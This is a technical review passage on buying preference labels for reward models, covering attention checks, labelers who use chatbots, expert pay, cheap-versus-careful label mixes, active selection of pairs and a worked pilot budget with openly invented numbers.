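Two papers by overlapping teams work out how a company could pay preference labelers for attention it can't observe directly. Liu, Cai and colleagues mix pairs with known answers into the ordinary work (*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, 2025). Liu, Wang and colleagues show a labeler some pairs twice and count how often the choice stays the same (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025).

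In the second paper's model, a labeler pays full attention to a share a of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. If m is how often a fully attentive labeler would pass a check, then

chance of passing a check = 0.5 + a × (m − 0.5).

The same formula applies when labelers are compared with an expert. This comparison works badly for preferences because attentive people often disagree with an expert, so m is low and inattention barely changes the result. The table gives the number of checks needed to tell a labeler who is always attentive from one who attends to 80% of pairs, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The values of m are invented but plausible.

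| Check | Always attentive | Attentive on 80% of pairs | Checks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known answer | 98% | 88% | About 60 |
| Same choice as before | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Same choice as an expert | 73% | 68% | About 1,100 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a best case for expert checks, in which the checker knows how many people would prefer each output. On three of four preference datasets, judging one labeller reliably still took 100 to 500 checks. They point out that a company that can afford so many expert checks could have the experts do the labelling.

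Both papers then add a contract that gives labelers base pay, plus a bonus if they pass enough checks. A labeler who is nearly certain to pass can reduce their effort, and will keep doing so until failure becomes a real risk. As a result, adding more checks doesn't make the bonus almost perfectly fair, as it would if effort stayed fixed.

The papers measure how much the company loses because it can't see annotators' attention directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under an all-or-nothing bonus. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on that rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with the bonus and 75% with steadily rising pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus because it lets the company hold effort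 close to a chosen standard.

These proofs apply to labelers who understand the contract, dislike risk and weigh the money against the effort. There is little evidence from real people. Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 workers on Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The test questions looked like all the others for 45 workers, and included an instruction such as "please select Response 2" for the other 45.

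Workers who passed the disguised questions were right on 92.2% of the ordinary pairs, and workers who failed them were right on 81.1%. For the obvious questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated the workers better, by 11 points instead of 7, but with seven ordinary pairs per worker this difference could easily be chance. All 90 workers could earn the bonus, so the trial doesn't test whether the bonus improved anyone's work. Two questions are also a weak check, because by the formula above, someone who attends to only half the pairs would pass both about 55% of the time.

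Liu, Wang and colleagues compared their repeat check with expert checks numerically, using existing preference data and assumed values for how often attentive people change their minds. The repeat check did better over a wide range of those values. Its weakness is that it assumes a careless labeller chooses at random. Someone who always picks the longer response makes the same choice when a pair is repeated and earns the full bonus.

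Test questions with known answers can also be too easy. Liu, Cai and colleagues picked pairs for which a reward model's prediction was almost certain. For a subjective task, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used items on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Such questions catch people who aren't reading, but almost any attentive person gets them right, so they can't identify who is good at hard pairs. If a project has only a few test questions, labelers can also learn to recognise them and save their effort for those. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred.

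### Labelers who ask a chatbot

A labeler who passes the work to a chatbot may do well on all of these checks, because a chatbot can answer easy test questions and will usually give the same verdict when it sees a pair again. Labelers who consult the same chatbot will also share its mistakes, and the developer will have paid human rates for labels it could have bought for about a cent each.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that OpenAI had thousands of contractors helping to improve its models and that several had lost their jobs for using AI. Internal rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). Neither report establishes how common AI use was among the contractors.

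The best measurement of AI use by online workers comes from research studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly to 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study, but only 1% of submissions involved it. Half of those submissions included choices, ratings or other fixed answers, and 55% involved personal responses such as preferences. Researchers almost always paid for the AI-assisted submissions, including in all 60 decided cases where the instructions clearly banned AI.

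Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted work, so a labelling project with 20 people could have no problem, or could have one person submitting hundreds of labels chosen by a chatbot. ChatGPT use was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks, so expert labelling may be more affected. The true rate of AI use may be higher than 1%, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services that the team couldn't see.

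In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a survey about drones and checked the written answers for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, but could not confirm any individual case. People have more reason to use a chatbot for writing than for clicking on a choice, so the risk is probably higher in projects that ask labelers to write reasons. In a survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen AI-written ones.

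Asking people not to use AI may be enough on a good platform. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use it. Blocking copy and paste made the data worse on Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker across many tasks, since removing the heaviest 5% of users would have cut the rate of AI use from 1% to 0.4%.

### What experts cost

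*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* paid general workers on Prolific $12 an hour in 2025. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) paid $16 to people who could reason about legal evidence. Professionals cost more. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature from 凤凰网, follows a writer who answered an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. The work was for Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

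The feature also reports that developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their own fields, after ratings of chatbot answers produced models that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test the result. On the writer's first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, spending several hours on each task. Expert work has been added to general labelling without replacing it. Her second project was ordinary rating of chatbot conversations, and thousands of OpenAI contractors were still assessing responses in September 2026.

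The first project stopped two days after she joined and was then cancelled. A developer that hires this way benefits little from training people.

At these rates, a professional at $45 an hour costs 2.8 to 3.75 times as much as a general worker. If the general worker is right 70% of the time and both work at the same speed, the professional has to be right about 84% to 89% of the time to be worth the extra money. The lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, at $125 an hour, would be worth it only if general workers were right less than about two thirds of the time, even if the lawyers were always right. Experts may still be worth that price where general workers make the same mistake as each other.

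These market reports cover wages, headcounts and spending, but none compares a reward model trained on experts' labels with one trained on general workers' labels. The billions spent are therefore evidence only that developers expect the expertise to be worth the money.

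## How should a budget be divided between cheap and careful labels?

A developer can buy both kinds of label for the same project. It can train on the cheap labels first and finish with the careful ones, or have people check only the pairs whose cheap labels are probably wrong.

### Cheap labels first, careful labels second

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the first approach on questions with two possible answers. They priced correct labels at an imaginary $1 each and cheap labels from a small language model at 10 cents. To find the best mix at each budget, they trained a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, on cheap labels and then on correct ones.

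| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Cheap labels as a share of the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | About 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | About 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The last column follows from the prices. At $257, nine labels in ten were cheap, but they took only about half the money.

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to reach the point where more would hardly help, so it should spend the whole budget on cheap ones. In the mixed regime, it can afford enough cheap labels to reach that point but not enough correct ones, so it should buy both. In the quality-dominant regime, it can afford enough correct labels and doesn't need cheap ones.

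The exchange-rate rule for random errors never favors a mix of cheap and careful labels. Under that rule, each new label adds the same amount of information, so the kind that gives more information per dollar is better at every budget, setup costs aside. In another of the paper's experiments, cheap labels were 70% accurate. By the rule, a correct label would be worth about six of these but cost as much as ten, so it would never be worth buying. Correct labels still worked better at large budgets, probably because a small model's mistakes follow patterns that a larger model can learn.

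The exact percentages are not very reliable. Accuracies varied by about 2 points between runs, and the table averages only three tasks. With five tasks, the best plan at about $1,024 included no cheap labels. The tasks also had right answers, and the cheap labeller was a model, whose errors may differ from those of a hurried person.

Larger models seemed to need fewer labels. On multiple-choice exam questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels were enough to elicit most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten labels, though Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence because OpenAI may already have prepared that model for such questions. Preference labelling is also partly a different problem. A large model may already contain the correct answer to an exam question, but someone has to supply the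 information that a particular developer wants short answers or thorough ones.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, a theoretical paper, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion about biased cheap labels. They consider a researcher who wants to estimate a statistic, such as how strongly hedging words are associated with politeness in online requests. Two AI models guess how polite each request is. For each request, the researcher can pay for a person's own score, or pay less for a person to say which AI guess is closer. They prove that the researcher always needs some of the full scores, because without them the estimate can converge on the wrong value. The cheaper judgments are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. The proof assumes that people always identify the closer guess, so it doesn't cover quick human labels that contain errors.

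### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had an AI model label everything and used people to correct it. Their method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a written description of what makes a response good.
2. The team trains a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, it calculates how far the reward model scores the chosen output above the rejected one. It then ranks the pairs from the largest lead to the smallest. At the bottom, the lead is negative, which means the reward model contradicts a label it trained on.
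4. The team reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, without asking anyone. People start labelling at the edge of that group, where the AI labels are still mostly wrong.
5. The next training set contains the human labels, repeated four times each, and the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking. The team leaves out many of the AI labels near the doubtful region, especially in early rounds.
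6. The team trains a new reward model, ranks the pairs again and repeats the process. The last reward model labels the whole dataset.

The study used a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. In total they labelled about 9,700 pairs from HH-RLHF (6% of the full dataset) and about 6,500 from OpenAI's Reddit summary comparisons (7%). Accuracy on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, and accuracy on the summaries rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

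The team then trained policies on several versions of the labels. An AI judge compared their responses with those of the starting model.

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with as many human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
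| Human labels after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row, the "full human annotation" that Xu and colleagues claim RLTHF matches, uses altered labels rather than the ones people originally gave. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summary data. They then treated the result as the truth in every experiment. The simulated human answers given to RLTHF therefore came from labels already cleaned using all the human annotation that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

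A real project would get noisier answers. If a quarter of them were wrong at random, each would be worth only a quarter as much as a clean one, and the 6% could rise to about 24%. The method is therefore a better argument for careful labels on selected pairs than for a small number of quick ones.

A few human labels also have little effect among many AI labels unless the developer gives them extra weight. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, the full method, which repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful AI labels, raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. Without those two steps, the same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8%.

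Like Cleanlab, the ranking can't expose an error that the AI labeller makes consistently, because the affected pairs are ranked near the top, where people seldom look. Xu and colleagues have a user check a few pairs from the top at the start, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. Checking a larger random sample of the confident labels would help protect against such errors, and on HH-RLHF, 500 checks would add only about 5% to the human labelling.

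### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Sometimes no AI judge can identify the responses the developer wants, for instance when the users belong to a community whose tastes differ from the usual ones. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (August 2026) tried using a small set of human labels to produce many more. They worked with activations, the thousands of internal numbers a language model computes when it reads a response. Using 500 labelled pairs, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers that separates chosen responses from rejected ones. They then used the probe to label about 50,000 more pairs and trained a policy on those labels with direct preference optimization.

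They compared this policy with policies trained directly on different numbers of original HH-RLHF labels. An AI judge picked the better response to each of 500 prompts.

| Original labels used for direct training | Models, out of five, for which the probe's labels did better |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 2,500 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 |

For most of the models, then, 500 labels achieved what would otherwise have taken between 1,000 and 2,500, though some of the wins were narrow. The gain is useful for a very small project but disappears once a developer can afford a few thousand labels. Fitting the probe on more than 500 labels brought little improvement.

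The probe matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 57–62% of the time. By the exchange-rate rule, 50,000 labels with 60% accuracy are worth about 2,000 of the originals (0.2² × 50,000), which is close to what the experiment found. That agreement is partly luck, because a probe's mistakes aren't random.

Galatolo and Beloucif report better results with IPO, a training method they found more tolerant of wrong labels, but those results are hard to trust. On the Nectar dataset, the largest model, when trained with IPO on random labels, beat the version trained on the probe's labels in 85% of comparisons, so something other than label quality must have decided the outcome.

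On PRISM, which contains feedback from people in many countries, chosen and rejected responses formed distinct groups in a model's activations before chatbot training. The difference mostly disappeared in the standard chatbot version. A developer serving users with unusual tastes might therefore do better to fit the probe on the earlier version.

### Which pairs are worth labelling?

A developer can also use the model to choose which pairs to label, which is called active learning. The simplest rule is to label the pairs with the smallest predicted margin, because their winners are hardest to predict. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* tested this rule with an 8-billion-parameter policy that generated eight responses to each prompt, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. Policies improved most when the team labelled the pair with the smallest margin, less with a random pair, and least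 with the pair with the largest margin. Spending more of the budget in early rounds worked slightly better than spending more in later ones, perhaps because later pairs come from a policy that the earlier labels trained.

But those labels came from a reward model, which, unlike people, labelled close pairs as reliably as clear ones. The Fisher information formula from the fourth section shows how much this difference matters. With perfect labels, an evenly matched pair is 2.4 times as informative as one that 88% of people would decide the same way. If labellers flip 10% of choices on the clear pair and 20% on the close one, the close pair is only about twice as informative. If they flip 40% on the close pair and still 10% on the clear one, the clear pair is more than four times as informative. With the clear pair's error rate at 10%, the two are equally informative when the close pair's is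 about 29%.

A small margin can also mean that there is nothing to learn. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to say whether a comment was positive or negative. Two of its answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on that pair would not help. The paper's method attaches 100 small scoring networks to one reward model and picks the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. A label is useless if every network gives the two outputs an even chance, but if some predict a 90% chance for the first output and others 10%, it will show which networks are wrong. For the same comment, this method picked "positive" and "Neutral."

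A policy trained on fewer than 20,000 choices matched one trained by an ordinary method on 200,000. Part of that tenfold saving came from collecting choices on the policy's latest outputs, whereas the ordinary method used only the starting model's outputs. A large reward model simulated the human choices. The thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, offer a third rule, which is to label pairs whose winner is still undecided. Suppose the estimated score difference for one pair lies between 0.5 and 3.5, and for another between −0.2 and 0.4. The first estimate is much less precise, but that pair's winner is already clear, so the label should go to the second pair. Zhao and Jun prove that a version of this rule needs close to the smallest possible number of labels to get the winner right on every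 pair. That goal weights near-ties and obvious cases equally, although a policy loses very little when a reward model misorders two nearly equal outputs.

Other work instead favours pairs with large gaps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models of very different sizes and tried several ways to choose one pair per prompt. An AI judge labelled the pairs. The table shows the improvement over the starting model.

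| How the team chose the pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | +4.6 points | +27.8 points |
| Most uncertain winner (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two outputs that both look good (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

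This result may differ from the earlier one because of where the candidate responses came from. When one policy writes all eight responses, a large predicted margin mostly marks a pair the policy has already learned to tell apart. When the responses come from 30 models, a large margin usually means that a strong model's answer is paired with a weak model's, and the policy benefits from learning to write like the strong model. Such pairs are also easier for people to label, so they avoid the objection to close pairs.

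Large gaps also have a drawback. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse the common practice of writing N responses and pairing the best with another. As N grows, each comparison becomes more decisive, but the dataset contains fewer comparisons between middling responses, so the reward model learns less about ranking them. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful. A larger N also means more reading per label if people have to find the best response themselves.

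*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then the pair with the largest margin. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, the rule brought no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, but it did stop the weakest model from occasionally losing much of its general ability. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long, though the extra computer time may matter little to a developer whose main expense is expert labour.

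Where the labeller is named, the language-model experiments in this part all used AI labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with crowd workers' labels, but on simulated control tasks instead of text. In that test, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random pairs. The paper suggests that the workers' labels mixed several preferences, which the methods couldn't represent.

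Choosing who labels a pair may be as useful as choosing the pair. Liu and colleagues' survey for statisticians describes methods that select the two together, so that a question about drug doses could go to a pharmacist and a question about tone to a general worker. For a developer training a reward model on human labels, a sensible default is to choose pairs at random after removing those with near-identical outputs. Any more sophisticated rule should first beat random selection in a small trial with the project's own labellers.

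### A pilot with 300 pairs

The best way to divide a budget depends on how accurate each kind of label is, how long it takes and the direction of its errors. A team can measure all of these in a pilot of 300 pairs, drawn at random from those it plans to label. If it intends to select close pairs, it should choose the pilot's pairs by the same rule, or the labels will look more accurate in the pilot than they will be in the real project.

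Two people label each pair quickly and a third labels it carefully, without seeing one another's choices. The team records the time for every label and uses the mean time, because a few very slow labels still cost money. Three other people then discuss every pair, including those on which the labels agree, because the labellers may have made the same mistake. They settle on a reference judgment for each pair before they see any of the labels.

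All the numbers from here on are invented. The quick labels take one minute each and use 10 hours in total, while the careful ones take three minutes each and use 15 hours. Three people discuss each pair for five minutes, which uses 75 hours of their combined time. The pilot uses 100 hours of a 1,000-hour budget. A project with 300 hours would need a smaller pilot.

The first quick label is right on 216 of the 300 pairs (72%) and the careful label on 252 (84%). The standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/300), which is 2.6 percentage points for the quick labels and 2.1 for the careful ones. At 80% accuracy, it would be 2.3 points.

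By the exchange-rate rule, one careful label is worth (0.68/0.44)², or about 2.4 quick ones, but it costs as much as three. The remaining 900 hours would buy 54,000 quick labels, or 18,000 careful ones worth about 43,000 quick labels. Quick labels look better, but the result could easily be different if the true accuracies are a few points away from the estimates:

| True accuracy of quick labels | True accuracy of careful labels | Worth of one careful label | Better buy if errors are random | Advantage in reward model accuracy |
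| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68% | 86% | 4.0 quick labels | Careful | 0.5 points |
| 72% | 84% | 2.4 | Quick | 0.4 points |
| 76% | 82% | 1.5 | Quick | 1.1 points |

The last column uses OpenAI's 2020 figure of 1.1 points per doubling of the data. Based on the pilot, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that careful labels are the better use of the budget. Halving the standard errors would take 900 more pairs and 300 more hours, which is far too much for a choice that makes a difference of about half a point.

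The direction of the errors matters more. If the two quick labellers made independent mistakes, both would be wrong on about 24 pairs (0.28² × 300). Suppose that both are wrong on 41. Either some pairs are much harder than others or the labellers share an error, so the team looks for what the wrong choices have in common. It should list a few suspects in advance, such as length, confident tone and position on the screen, because a search through dozens of features will turn up some patterns by chance. Here, length stands out:

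| Output that the reference judgment favours | Pairs | First quick label wrong | Careful label wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The longer one | 165 | 25 (15%) | 22 (13%) |
| The shorter one | 135 | 59 (44%) | 26 (19%) |

The gap between 15% and 44% is more than five standard errors. The gap for careful labels could be due to chance. Overall, the longer output is preferred in 55% of the reference judgments, 56% of the careful labels and 66% of the quick ones.

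The cheapest remedy is to add a line about length to the instructions. New labellers can test it on the same 300 pairs in five hours. If it works, the team can spend nearly the whole budget on quick labels.

The team could then spend 650 hours on 39,000 quick labels and 250 hours on 5,000 careful ones, keeping half of the careful labels for testing. Having fewer quick labels lowers accuracy by about half a point compared with collecting 54,000 of them, but the team can now correct the preference for length. A share calculated from 2,500 labels has a sampling error of about 1 point, which is small compared with the 10-point difference between the quick and careful labels.

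Simply mixing the two sets wouldn't correct the bias toward longer outputs, because the longer output would still win 65% of the combined training labels. The team has to train on the careful labels last, give them more weight, or use them to set a penalty for length. It can then use the other 2,500 careful labels to check whether the correction worked.

The 44% error rate on pairs where the shorter output is better has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true rate could be just over 50%, the point at which extra quick labels start to do harm. The team could check this by collecting five more quick labels on each of those 135 pairs, which would take about 11 hours. If the majority is wrong on a large share of them, the team should move several hundred hours from quick labels to careful ones.
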